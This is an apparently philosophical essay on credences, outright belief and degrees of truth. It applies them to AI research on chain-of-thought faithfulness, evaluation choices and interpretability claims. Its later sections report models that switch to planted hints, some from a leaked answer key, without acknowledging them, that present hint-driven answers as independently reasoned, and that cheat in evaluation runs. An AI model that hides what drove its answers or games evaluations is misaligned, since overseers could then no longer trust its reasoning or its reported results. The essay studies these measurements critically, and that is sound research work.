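Some philosophers hold that any body of evidence permits only one rational set of credences. Permissivists think it can permit several, and on that view all three colleagues may be rational. Their disagreement would also shrink as evidence came in. Five more successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would take the sceptic to 0.995 and the enthusiast to 0.9996, but only if they agree on that ratio. If the sceptic thinks a hard push would flip the verdicts in any case, the same five successes will barely change his credence.

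I don't think defenders of yes-or-no belief can press the objection very hard.

Someone who weighs evidence without numbers also starts out with some inclination to accept or reject a claim, but her colleagues can't see how strong it is.

### Numbers that are too exact

Nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence is 0.30 or 0.31. Joyce himself calls it "absurd" to suppose that people have an exact credence in every claim, and treats the idea as a useful fiction. Schwarz (2026), in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, adds that the state of mind isn't itself numerical. A scale from 0 to 100 would work as well as one from 0 to 1, and on an account he finds attractive, the numbers represent which claims a person is more confident of than others.

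People often answer the charge of false precision by replacing the number with a range. The result is called an imprecise credence, formally a set of credence functions, each of which is one way of making a vague opinion exact. A researcher who can't choose between 0.10 and 0.60 as a starting point can update every value in between, and after the two tests her range is 0.16 to 0.72. The range is slightly wider than before, which accurately reflects how little the tests settled. It would take the five further successes to narrow it to almost nothing.

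Ranges also have problems. Their endpoints are exact numbers too, and are no easier to justify than 0.30 was. A person who tries to be completely open-minded by using a range that covers every value between 0 and 1 can never learn anything, because the range still covers all of them after any update of this kind.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

The arguments for probabilism apply to a fixed list of claims, which philosophers call an agenda. Adding a claim's negation makes the list complete in a sense, since one of the two must be true. But to say how probable a result is if the claim is false, a researcher has to think of the ways it could be false, and she may miss some.

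Suppose she learns after both tests that a push of that size along almost any direction tends to flip the model's verdicts. She now thinks the intervention had a 0.6 chance of succeeding even if the claim was false. Its likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 4/3, and her final credence drops from 0.42 to 0.20 without another experiment. Conditionalization doesn't cover this change, because she has revised the chances she put into the rule. She could have reserved some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but it is hard to say how likely a result is under a hypothesis nobody has described.

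The accuracy argument also doesn't help anyone decide what to put on the list. If a person's accuracy is her average Brier score, she can get a perfect score by being certain of one logical truth and having no other opinions. So Levi's point that inquirers want information as well as freedom from error applies to credences too. None of this favours yes-or-no belief, since someone who believed the claim outright after the first test would have overlooked the same alternative.

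### Belief as high credence

If credences are basic, the obvious account of yes-or-no belief is that a person believes whatever she is confident enough of. Under the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, it is rational to believe a claim if and only if it is rational to have a credence in it above some threshold.

Critics ask why the threshold should be at one point and not another. *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, by Douven and Rott, lists proposals including 0.62, 0.72, 0.9 and 0.99. One answer is that the threshold depends on how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose a true belief has value R, a false one has value −W, and suspending judgement has value zero. Believing a claim with credence p then has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when p is above W / (R + W). If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 0.9. Two people who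 both have a credence of 0.65 in a claim can therefore differ over whether to believe it, because one of them considers error worse than the other does.

A harder problem is that the resulting beliefs can contradict one another. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. With a threshold of 0.9, a person should believe that each ticket will lose and also that one of them will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, since a large enough lottery will bring the problem back for any threshold below 1.

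The preface paradox raises the same problem in ordinary research. Suppose a paper makes 50 independent claims, and its author has a credence of 0.95 in each. Her credence that all 50 are true should then be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, which leaves about 0.92 that at least one is false. With a threshold of 0.9 for belief, she should believe each claim and also believe that at least one of them is false.

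Her credences, 0.95 for each claim and 0.08 for all of them together, follow the rules of probability and involve no contradiction. The paradox arises only when she turns them into beliefs and expects to be able to combine those beliefs. Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, would give up that expectation. Keefe thinks the threshold for belief is vague, like the height at which a person counts as tall, and that people may reason from a few of their beliefs together but not from a great many.

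The expected values support her to some extent. If the author gains 1 point for each true belief and loses 9 for each false one, believing all 50 claims is worth 47.5 − 22.5 = 25 points on average. Also believing that at least one of them is false adds a little more, so she does better with contradictory beliefs than by suspending judgement. But with a threshold of 0.9, the "few" claims she can combine are only two (joint probability 0.9025), because three fall below the threshold (0.857). She therefore couldn't count on being able to believe the conclusion of even a short argument from her own results.

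### Belief as certainty

Setting the threshold at 1 removes both paradoxes. The author is not certain of any of her 50 claims, so she believes none of them. If she were certain of several, she could also believe their conjunction. A threshold of 1 also seems less arbitrary than any other, because it separates some doubt from none. Dylan Dodd argues for this threshold by comparing belief to a map. A map that puts Amsterdam to the north-east of Paris rules out its being to the west, and he thinks that believing a claim likewise means ruling out that it is false.

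Keefe answers that a person can draw a map to try out a hypothesis. The map excludes other arrangements, but it doesn't show how likely it is to be accurate. The bigger problem is that people are hardly ever certain. If belief required certainty, they would have almost no beliefs, and most statements about what other people believe would be false.

Roger Clarke tries to avoid this by letting credences vary with context. Someone who is ignoring far-fetched possibilities can have a credence of 1 that Strasbourg is in France, and a lower one once those possibilities come up. Keefe objects that even someone who is ignoring them wouldn't think it fair to bet everything she owns to win £1 if Strasbourg is in France. She also points out that taking possible errors seriously can make people more confident. An author who has thought through how a claim could be wrong, and found arguments against each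 possibility, has better reason to put the claim in her paper than one who never considered them. Clarke's account has trouble with this, because it ties certainty to ignoring such possibilities.

### Stable belief

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory tries to keep the threshold for belief below 1 without letting beliefs contradict one another. On this theory, a person believes a claim only if her credence in it is above the threshold and would stay there if she learned anything compatible with what she believes. The claim that ticket 1 will lose the lottery fails this test. If she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, her credence in that claim would fall from 0.999 to 0.5.

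The author's claims fail it too. If she learned that her first two claims weren't both true, her credence in the first would fall from 0.95 to 0.49. If she considers every combination of true and false among the 50 claims, the only uncertain thing she may believe at a threshold of 0.9 is that at least one claim is true. But if she considers the first claim by itself, she may believe it, so what she may believe depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities.

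Rott had already argued, in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, that stability theory may be too sceptical for real life. Douven and Rott report that, at a threshold of 0.9, randomly chosen credences over four possibilities lead to at least one belief short of certainty 78% of the time under the Lockean thesis and 16% under stability theory. Real people's credences aren't random, so these figures don't show how many actual beliefs would survive, but the 50-claim paper suggests that the problem is not confined to artificial cases.

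Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly's rule is more permissive. It rules out any possibility that is much less probable than the most probable one. The table applies all four accounts to the two paradoxes, using a threshold of 0.9 where one is needed and keeping every possibility separate.

| Account | Ticket 1 will lose | Claim 1 is true | All 50 claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| High credence (Lockean thesis) | believe | believe | disbelieve |
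| Certainty | suspend | suspend | suspend |
| Stability (Leitgeb) | suspend | suspend | suspend |
| Relative odds (Lin and Kelly) | suspend | believe | believe |

Lin and Kelly's rule keeps the author's beliefs consistent, but it has her believe that her whole paper is correct when her credence in that is 0.08. The single most probable outcome is that every claim is true. Any particular outcome with one error is 19 times less probable, so the rule excludes all such outcomes, even though some error is very likely. Of the four, the Lockean thesis stays closest to her credences. It gives her contradictory beliefs, but that seems a less serious problem than believing the whole paper is correct or having almost no beliefs at all.

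### Whether there is anything to derive

Schwarz suspects that it is a confusion to look for a relation between yes-or-no belief and degrees of confidence. Desires vary in strength, and nobody asks how they relate to a second kind of desire that has no strength. He thinks the same may be true of belief, and that the yes-or-no word "believes" may not describe a separate yes-or-no state. Asking whether the author "believes" a claim at 0.95 would then be like asking whether a man of a certain height is "tall". The lottery and preface paradoxes would show that people use the word loosely, and a list of the author's credences would leave out nothing about what she believes.

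He also rejects the reverse attempt to explain credences as outright beliefs about probability. Holton's view is close to this. A researcher could think the evidence makes a claim improbable and still be confident of it and willing to bet on it. She may be unreasonable, but the description makes sense, and it wouldn't if her confidence were just her belief about what the evidence supports.

This is a good reply to Holton but a weaker one to Ross and Schroeder. On their account, two people with the same credence in a claim can reason differently because only one of them treats it as true, and a list of their credences would not show that difference.

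## Claims that are themselves a matter of degree

Someone who believes a claim outright and someone who gives it a credence of 0.7 both assume that the claim is either true or false. Many disputed claims about language models may be neither. One respondent told Højer and colleagues that intelligence has no threshold. Asking that respondent for a probability wouldn't have helped, because if no line separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones, there is no true-or-false claim to assign a probability to.

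The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes this complaint more generally. He thinks most interesting claims are true to some degree, and that people who attach credences to them are answering a badly formed question.

### Degrees of truth

Ngo argues against the view that an ideal reasoner gives every claim a credence and updates it as evidence comes in. He accepts that this works for questions like whether a stranger's name is Mark, where learning that the name has one syllable rules out some possibilities. But most claims contain words without sharp boundaries. Calling something "large" gets truer as the thing gets larger. "The shop is 500 metres away" may be true as an approximation and false to the nearest metre. Whether a claim is true also depends on context. In an example from the writer David Chapman, someone asks whether there is any water in the fridge, is told there is, can't find it,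 and learns that it is in the cells of an aubergine.

Ngo suggests that claims that are a matter of degree have truth values between 0 and 1, which are different from credences. Someone who has measured the distance to the shop as 520 metres has no doubt about the distance, but may still say that "the shop is 500 metres away" is only nearly true.

The more important half of Ngo's argument is that people should reason with models instead of single claims. A model in this sense is a simplified picture of some part of the world, such as the Earth as a sphere. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that a sphere has the same radius in every direction. Together these claims imply that the Earth has the same radius everywhere, which would mean there are no mountains. Ngo concludes that ordinary logic can't be used to combine mostly true claims, and that people should judge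 the model as a whole. The spherical model is closer to the truth than a flat one, and it is useful for astronomy but not for choosing where to ski.

Ngo's best examples are scientific theories. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, and general relativity is probably not quite true either, since it conflicts with quantum mechanics. Someone can give both a credence near 0 without making a mistake in probability, but those credences don't show that both theories are far closer to the truth than Aristotle's physics. Ngo adds that scientists spend most of their effort constructing theories, and the rule for updating credences gives almost no guidance on how to do that. He would keep the rule for cases in which someone has already thought of every hypothesis and only one of them is exactly true.

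Ngo admits that he can't define a degree of truth. Karl Popper tried to define how close a theory is to the truth, but his definition failed for technical reasons, and nobody has since found one that is widely accepted. Ngo now calls most formal accounts of degrees of truth useless. So the proposal mainly explains why a credence in "the model is intelligent" is unsatisfying, without supplying a better number.

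### Whether the vagueness is only in the words

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, thinks Ngo misplaces the vagueness. It is more useful to say that the 500 metres given for the shop is off by 20 metres than to give the claim a degree of truth. "Large" has several meanings, and listeners use context to choose among them. A truth value of 0.8 loses the information about which meaning is intended. The same reply works for Newton. The claim that his mechanics predicts the position of Mars to within a given error is true or false, and a person can have an ordinary credence in it.

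Other critics suggest asking the speaker to replace the vague word, and to keep clarifying until the remaining ambiguity no longer matters. Ngo doubts that the speaker always has an answer. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. He may never have considered whether "humanity" includes descendants whom genetic engineering has turned into another species, people who exist only as computer uploads, or people in frozen storage awaiting revival. If so, nothing he had in mind determines whether he meant to include them. The critics can accept this, because he can still choose a meaning now, and he only needs to resolve the ambiguities that would affect a decision. But defining extinction precisely can be much harder than making a rough forecast of it.

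Wentworth also argues that ordinary probability can handle the remaining vagueness by treating the sentence's meaning as another unknown. Suppose a listener is 0.85 confident that "sphere" means something roughly round and 0.15 confident that it means something exactly round. She knows that the Earth is roughly but not exactly round, so her credence that "the Earth is a sphere" is true should be 0.85.

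Ngo objects that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. Say the listener above gives 0.85 to the claim that the Earth is a sphere, and is certain that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre. She must then give at least 0.85 to the claim that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, which is plainly false. The objection doesn't work against this listener because she shouldn't be certain of the statement about spheres. It is true only if "sphere" means something exactly round, so she should give it 0.15, and the laws of probability then allow her to give the false conclusion a credence of 0.

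A more serious difficulty, which Wentworth accepts as a consequence of his view, is that the listener might learn everything about the physical world, including the state of the speaker's brain, and still be unsure what the sentence meant. Her 0.85 resembles the credence of the woman at the bus stop, except that the woman could in principle find out whether the bus had gone. If another fully informed listener gave the same sentence 0.4, the two would disagree only about what a word meant. The mathematics permits such credences, but nobody could ever check them. It seems better to fix the meaning first and then ask for a credence.

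Ngo's side has a more modest version of degrees of truth, which ranks claims by how true they are without giving them exact numbers. People may disagree about how little hair makes a man bald, but anyone who calls one man bald must say the same of a man with less hair. Speakers may apply different thresholds, but they apply them to the same scale. One can check whether faithfulness works like this, because a researcher has applied three different standards to the same set of answers.

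### Three counts of the same answers

The claim that a model's chain of thought is faithful sounds like a yes-or-no claim. To test it, researchers often plant a hint in a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether it acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, asked how much the result depends on the way researchers check for that acknowledgement.

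As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, he collected the answers from 12 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. One cited a Stanford professor, for instance, and another was a statement that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Young kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, which numbered 10,276 for the five kinds of hint that consist of words.

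He then classified every case in three ways:

- A keyword search used 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A pipeline began with the same kind of search and passed whatever the search missed to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. It said yes in 69.7%.

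Young gives an example of reasoning that the keyword search and the Sonnet judge classify differently. A model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the hint. The Sonnet judge counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the hint as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, and they are if the question is what "acknowledge" means. But if faithfulness is the extent to which the reasoning reflects what produced the answer, the Sonnet judge's reading is more accurate. The model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably misleading.

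The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh under the Sonnet judge (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. But under all three methods, Seed-1.6-Flash is last and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is first or second.

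### "More than half of these answers acknowledge the hint"

A vague claim can still be safe to assert. For example, "More than half of these answers acknowledge the hint" is true of the full set under all three classifiers, so readers can accept it without first deciding what "acknowledge" means. The table compares the pipeline with the Sonnet judge for each kind of hint. Its last two columns count the answers that only one of them classed as faithful.

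| What the hint told the model | Answers | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Pipeline only | Sonnet judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert favours this answer (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| You chose this answer before (consistency) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| The question's data tags list this answer (metadata) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| The grading system expects this answer (grader) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
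| A leaked answer key gives this answer (unethical) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 |

For consistency hints, the claim is true under the pipeline and false under the Sonnet judge. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because with 650 answers chance would move either figure by only a few percentage points, and the two are 33 points apart. A researcher who has seen both counts and still says she is 0.5 confident of the claim hasn't decided what she is claiming. For sycophancy hints, the claim is true, but only just under the Sonnet judge, and it is false under every classifier when Seed-1.6-Flash is considered by itself.

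The last two columns also test the comparison with baldness. If the pipeline and the Sonnet judge applied a lax and a strict threshold to a single scale of faithfulness, every answer that passed the strict one would pass the lax one too. This was almost true for sycophancy hints, where the Sonnet judge accepted only two answers that the pipeline rejected, but not for any other kind of hint. For metadata hints, the Sonnet judge is the more lenient of the two, partly because it counts indirect references such as a remark about the "expected format". In total, it accepted 722 answers that the pipeline rejected. Some of these must be errors by one classifier or the other, but errors wouldn't explain why the pipeline is stricter for some hints and the Sonnet judge for others. Faithfulness, as these methods measure it, has more than one dimension, so even a well-defined degree of truth would leave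 out something important.

### How far to trust the counts

Young's two papers are single-author preprints based on the same data, and no human readers labelled any of the answers. The classifiers could therefore all be wrong about a case, and nobody knows which of them comes closest to what careful people would say. The three models in the pipeline also received at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought. OLMo-3.1-32B typically wrote over 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is much longer, so the three models may have missed acknowledgements that the Sonnet judge found.

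Young's keyword results are inconsistent. They average 74.4% across the 12 models, as he reports, but about 82% across the five kinds of hint, although both averages cover the same answers. The table above therefore leaves out the keyword search. The pipeline and Sonnet figures are consistent with one another.

The boundary between "mention" and "reliance" is also less clear than Young suggests. According to *Lie to Me*, the three models in the pipeline answered the same question as the Sonnet judge: whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The pipeline therefore mixes the two criteria, accepting a bare mention if the keyword search catches it and otherwise testing for reliance.

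Another doubt is whether the hint caused the switch in all 10,276 cases. A model that could easily give either of two answers might switch after any change to the question, and sometimes the new answer will happen to be the one in the hint. In those cases, the reasoning has no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Such accidents would matter most for consistency hints, where only 650 answers switched in nearly 6,000 attempts, compared with 3,232 for the leaked answer key. In a sixth condition, Young gave no hint in words but moved the target answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched to it. If a similar number of the 650 were accidents, the true rate of acknowledgement for consistency hints would be higher than 35.5%, perhaps close to half.

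None of this undermines his main result, that the choice of classifier makes a large difference, because he can show that by comparing the two counts even if neither is correct.

### Other measures of faithfulness

A count also depends on which text researchers search. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a short answer for the user. Young found keywords for the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, whether "the model discloses the hint" is true can depend on whether someone reads the chain of thought or only the final answer.

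Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to avoid hints and keywords. They divide faithfulness into three properties. The reasoning is sufficient if it is enough to determine the answer. It is complete if the question contains no information about the answer that the reasoning leaves out. It is necessary if changing the reasoning would change the answer. A chain of thought can have any of these without the others. For example, if a model settled on an answer immediately and then wrote an excellent argument for it, the argument would be sufficient but not necessary.

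They checked their measures on two models, using questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Most of the new measures also scored Qwen higher, but one measure of necessity scored DeepSeek higher, by a statistically significant margin. That measure blocks the model from reading its own reasoning as it answers and records how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift, which was less for Qwen than for DeepSeek.

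Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is biased. They may be right, since their other measure of necessity, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning, agreed with the judges. But their argument assumes that the model that acknowledges hints more often must also depend more on its reasoning, and they themselves say that a chain of thought can be necessary and still omit relevant information. Qwen might acknowledge hints more often but depend less on its reasoning. The conflict between the two measures of necessity is harder to dismiss as a matter of words, because both are supposed to measure the same property.

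### The same problem with capabilities

Claims about what models can do also depend on measurement choices. Suppose an evaluator estimates how long a task a new model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, and the model cheats in some runs. The estimate might be 10 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 70 hours if the evaluator discards them, and 250 hours if they count as successes. The claim that the model can do tasks that take a person a full working day would be true under all three rules, but the claim that it can do tasks that take a 40-hour week would be true only under the last two.

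Suppose a model takes a test made of puzzles, using a harness, the software that presents the puzzles and carries out the model's moves. The model solves 60% of the puzzles with one harness and nearly all of them with another that was adapted to it. Someone who says the model has practically solved the test and someone who says it still fails 40% of it could both be reading the results correctly.

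Neither case requires degrees of truth. Calling "the model has practically solved the test" 0.8 true would be odd, because reporting the two scores with a note on each harness is just as short and gives the reader more information.

### Disagreements that survive a precise claim

Two people who argue over whether Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B is more faithful may have nothing left to dispute once each says which classifier they mean. Qwen is 27 points ahead under one classifier and 13 points behind under the other, and both people can accept both results. The same is true of the argument about the puzzle test. Researchers call this kind of restatement operationalisation when it ends in a test that anyone can check. Operationalisation also makes it possible to score people's predictions.

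Other disagreements remain and become clearer. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 94.8% of cases under the pipeline and 74.8% under the Sonnet judge. That gap comes entirely from the classifiers. An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues reported only 39%. Young treats all three figures as measurements of different things, but *Lie to Me* also explains the low one by noting that Chen's hints were less explicit and that the model may have changed between the two studies. Nobody yet knows how much each contributed. Someone could test this by running Chen's hints with Young's judge. Until then, a researcher can sensibly have a credence of, say, 0.6 that the rate would be below 50%. She can also have a credence about whether the next DeepSeek model will score higher on the same test.

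People can also agree on every number and disagree about which one matters. Someone who wants a human reviewer to notice that a hint was present may be satisfied if the model mentions it, while someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer will want evidence that the model relied on the hint. Their purposes differ, so neither more data nor more careful wording will settle the disagreement.

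Ngo's position is strongest where nobody can find a restatement that both sides accept, as in the dispute over whether language models understand what they read. Asking about test scores instead would replace that dispute with a different one. Assigning the claim a degree of truth doesn't help either, because neither side could say what would make "the model understands" 0.6 true rather than 0.4.

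Faithfulness is different because it also depends on how the model produced its answer. The chain of thought contributed to that answer to some measurable extent, or not at all. Young's classifiers use only the text, so they can't show how much it contributed, and two researchers who agree on all his counts can still disagree about it.

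## How strong a claim the evidence on a model's internals supports

To find out how a model produced an answer, researchers have to look beyond its text and study its activations, the numbers each layer computes. They have three main ways to do this.

One way to get evidence about a model's internals is to train a probe on one layer's activations from many prompts, each labelled, for instance, by whether the model refused the request. If the probe predicts the label on new prompts, researchers say they can decode refusal from that layer.

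Researchers can also intervene on the model's internals. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, often by setting it to zero, and measure how much the model's performance drops. In activation patching, they save some activations from one prompt and insert them while the model processes another. If the model's answer to the second prompt changes, the patched component can affect that answer.

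A single number in a layer rarely means anything by itself, so researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a list of tens of thousands. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "legal terms".

### Three levels of causal claim

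Papers that use these methods often say that a head "computes" something or that a feature "represents" it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims into three levels borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
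| Association | Do the activations in a layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model uses this information |
| Intervention | Does changing the layer change how often the model refuses? | Changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model gave in, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | Whether it would work on other prompts |

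Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. For example, a probe might predict refusal perfectly because an earlier layer detects violent words, and this detection separately affects the activations in the probed layer and whether the model refuses. Changing those activations would then have no effect on refusal.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. A researcher can run a model again on the same prompt, with the same random draws and one set of activations replaced, and see whether it refuses. Verification is difficult when the claim is about a concept. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

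### Ruling out rival mechanisms

Activation patching can show that changing a set of components is enough to change a model's behaviour, but changing another set may have the same effect. Similarly, someone who flips a switch and sees a hallway lamp come on has shown that this switch can control the lamp, but not that it is the only one. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat "this is the mechanism" as a further claim, which also requires researchers to rule out the alternatives.

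Evidence identifies an explanation when it rules out every alternative. Usually it leaves several explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare these to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. For a circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out a task, researchers should at least test whether the components are enough, by restoring them in a damaged run, and whether the model needs them, by removing them from a normal run. Even a circuit that passes both tests may be one of several descriptions that fit the results.

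Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions researchers need to infer a mechanism from a result. Researchers who use patching must assume that the chosen components account for every route to the behaviour, that the patch doesn't activate a route the model doesn't normally use, and that the measured behaviour is the one they care about. Those who use sparse autoencoders must assume that the features are the model's own units and not just one convenient way of dividing up its activations.

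Both sets of assumptions have failed in practice. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the expected change through a dormant route that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. If the features were the model's own units, the autoencoder's size shouldn't affect so much which ones it finds.

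### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also measured how often papers' wording implies more than their methods can show. They assigned one level to the method and another to the wording of each of 186 claims from 50 papers. Probing counted as association, and ablation and patching as intervention. In the wording, "predicts" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as the third level. One claim had no method to grade, which left 185.

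The wording was stronger than the method supported in 99 of these claims, or 53.5% (95% confidence interval 44 to 63%). Of these, 76 were one level too strong, typically because a patching result was described as "the circuit". The other 23 were two levels too strong, such as a claim that the model "encodes" something when the only evidence was a probe. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the overstatement. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in applied work. Joshi and colleagues also tried a more conservative coding, which cleared 12 claims whose only fault was a definite article or a conventional verb and lowered the overall rate to 47.0%.

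These figures depend heavily on who did the grading. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations under human oversight. Fact-checking against the original papers covered only 12 of the 50. Of the 43 claims checked, 16% needed corrections, mostly to where in the paper the claim appeared. Seven language models then graded all the claims again from the same instructions. Their agreement on the size of the gaps was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The share of claims they rated too strong ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 rated 42% too strong when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% the first time. The interval of 44 to 63% accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of grader, which made a bigger difference here.

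Joshi and colleagues chose the papers to cover the main methods, without formal stratification, so even perfect grading would not have produced an estimate for the whole field. They also coded hedged claims at full strength, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". If a paper called its result "the circuit" and later admitted that there might be others, they disregarded the admission.

The inconsistent treatment of "encodes" is a particular problem. The graders' instructions put it at the third level, but the checklist for authors at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, so a probing paper that says "encodes" complies with the checklist. The audit is good evidence that readers can easily take more from these papers than the experiments support, but poor evidence for any particular percentage. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it to show that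 the findings are unreliable.

Lin and Liu checked papers for a different habit, which they call validation-metric substitution. A paper does this when it reports a score, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces, instead of stating the assumptions that its causal claim needs. None of the ten papers they selected by hand had a section on identification assumptions, and eight made the substitution fully or in part. In a larger set of 30 papers, again none had such a section. They counted 19 substitutions in that set under a strict rule for resolving disagreements between the two coders and 26 under a permissive one.

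The second audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its two coders read only titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention a section on assumptions, so they would have found almost none even if the papers had them. The coders also agreed poorly on how much a paper disclosed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The audit of ten papers did search the main texts, but it had only one coder.

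Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that identifies it. In the main text, authors would list their assumptions, describe what would test or count against each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. One objection is that authors would soon fill such sections with boilerplate, though Lin and Liu hope reviewers would catch this. Even a dull list would help a reader who doubts one assumption see which conclusions depend on it.

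### What a bare "yes" leaves out

The levels matter for belief because people often ask about several claims at once. Suppose a colleague asks a researcher whether a direction in a model's activations is responsible for refusal, and she says yes. She could mean any of these claims, each of which includes the one before it.

| Claim | Her credence |
|---|---|
| Refusal is decodable from this direction | 0.97 |
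| That is true, and changing the direction changes refusal on the tested prompts | 0.80 |
| Both are true, and no other mechanism in the model produces refusal | 0.25 |

Her credences can't rise as she goes down the table, because a claim can't be more probable than something it entails. She gives 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 to the possibility that the direction affects refusal but is not the only influence on it, 0.17 to the possibility that it predicts refusal without affecting it, and 0.03 to the possibility that it doesn't predict refusal at all. So she thinks the direction is probably one influence among several, and her colleague couldn't have guessed that from "yes".

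Defenders of yes-or-no belief can fix most of this by asking about each claim separately. The researcher might believe the first two and suspend judgement on the last. But if belief requires a confidence of at least 0.9, she would suspend judgement on both of the last two, even though she thinks one is probably true and the other probably false.

The credences are in order only because each claim includes the ones above it. Joshi and colleagues' three levels don't entail one another on their own. For example, ablating an entire layer may change how often a model refuses by making it incoherent, even if no probe can decode refusal from that layer. Someone could then reasonably be more confident of the intervention claim than of the association claim.

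### Scores that random networks can match

People can't interpret tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have automated the work. One language model writes an explanation of a feature from passages that activate it, and a model then uses the explanation to predict where else the feature is active. Researchers often take accurate predictions as a sign that the autoencoder has found something the original model learned.

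In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In some versions they also randomised the parameters that represent individual words, so those copies kept nothing the originals had learned in training. Even so, explanations of features from the random copies of the largest model scored about as well as those from the model itself. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word entered the model as fresh noise.

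A random network can do this well because it still passes on information about which words are in the text. An autoencoder can pick out a feature that responds to a single word, and an explanation like "the word Tuesday" is easy to confirm. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few words, while features from the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range.

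Suppose a feature gets a high score 90% of the time if the model learned it and 85% of the time if it didn't. A high score has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, and should raise a credence of 0.50 only to 0.51. A researcher who collects a thousand well-explained features has a useful catalogue but very little evidence about whether training put them there. The ratio is higher in some settings. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in smaller models, and an earlier study found that the scores separated the two well in one-layer models.

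In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted what the autoencoder could learn without changing the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. Its explanations scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. However, this version could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what the explanations describe. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the patterns of activity at random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The explanation score therefore depends on what the autoencoder learns, but it is little evidence of whether the directions are right.

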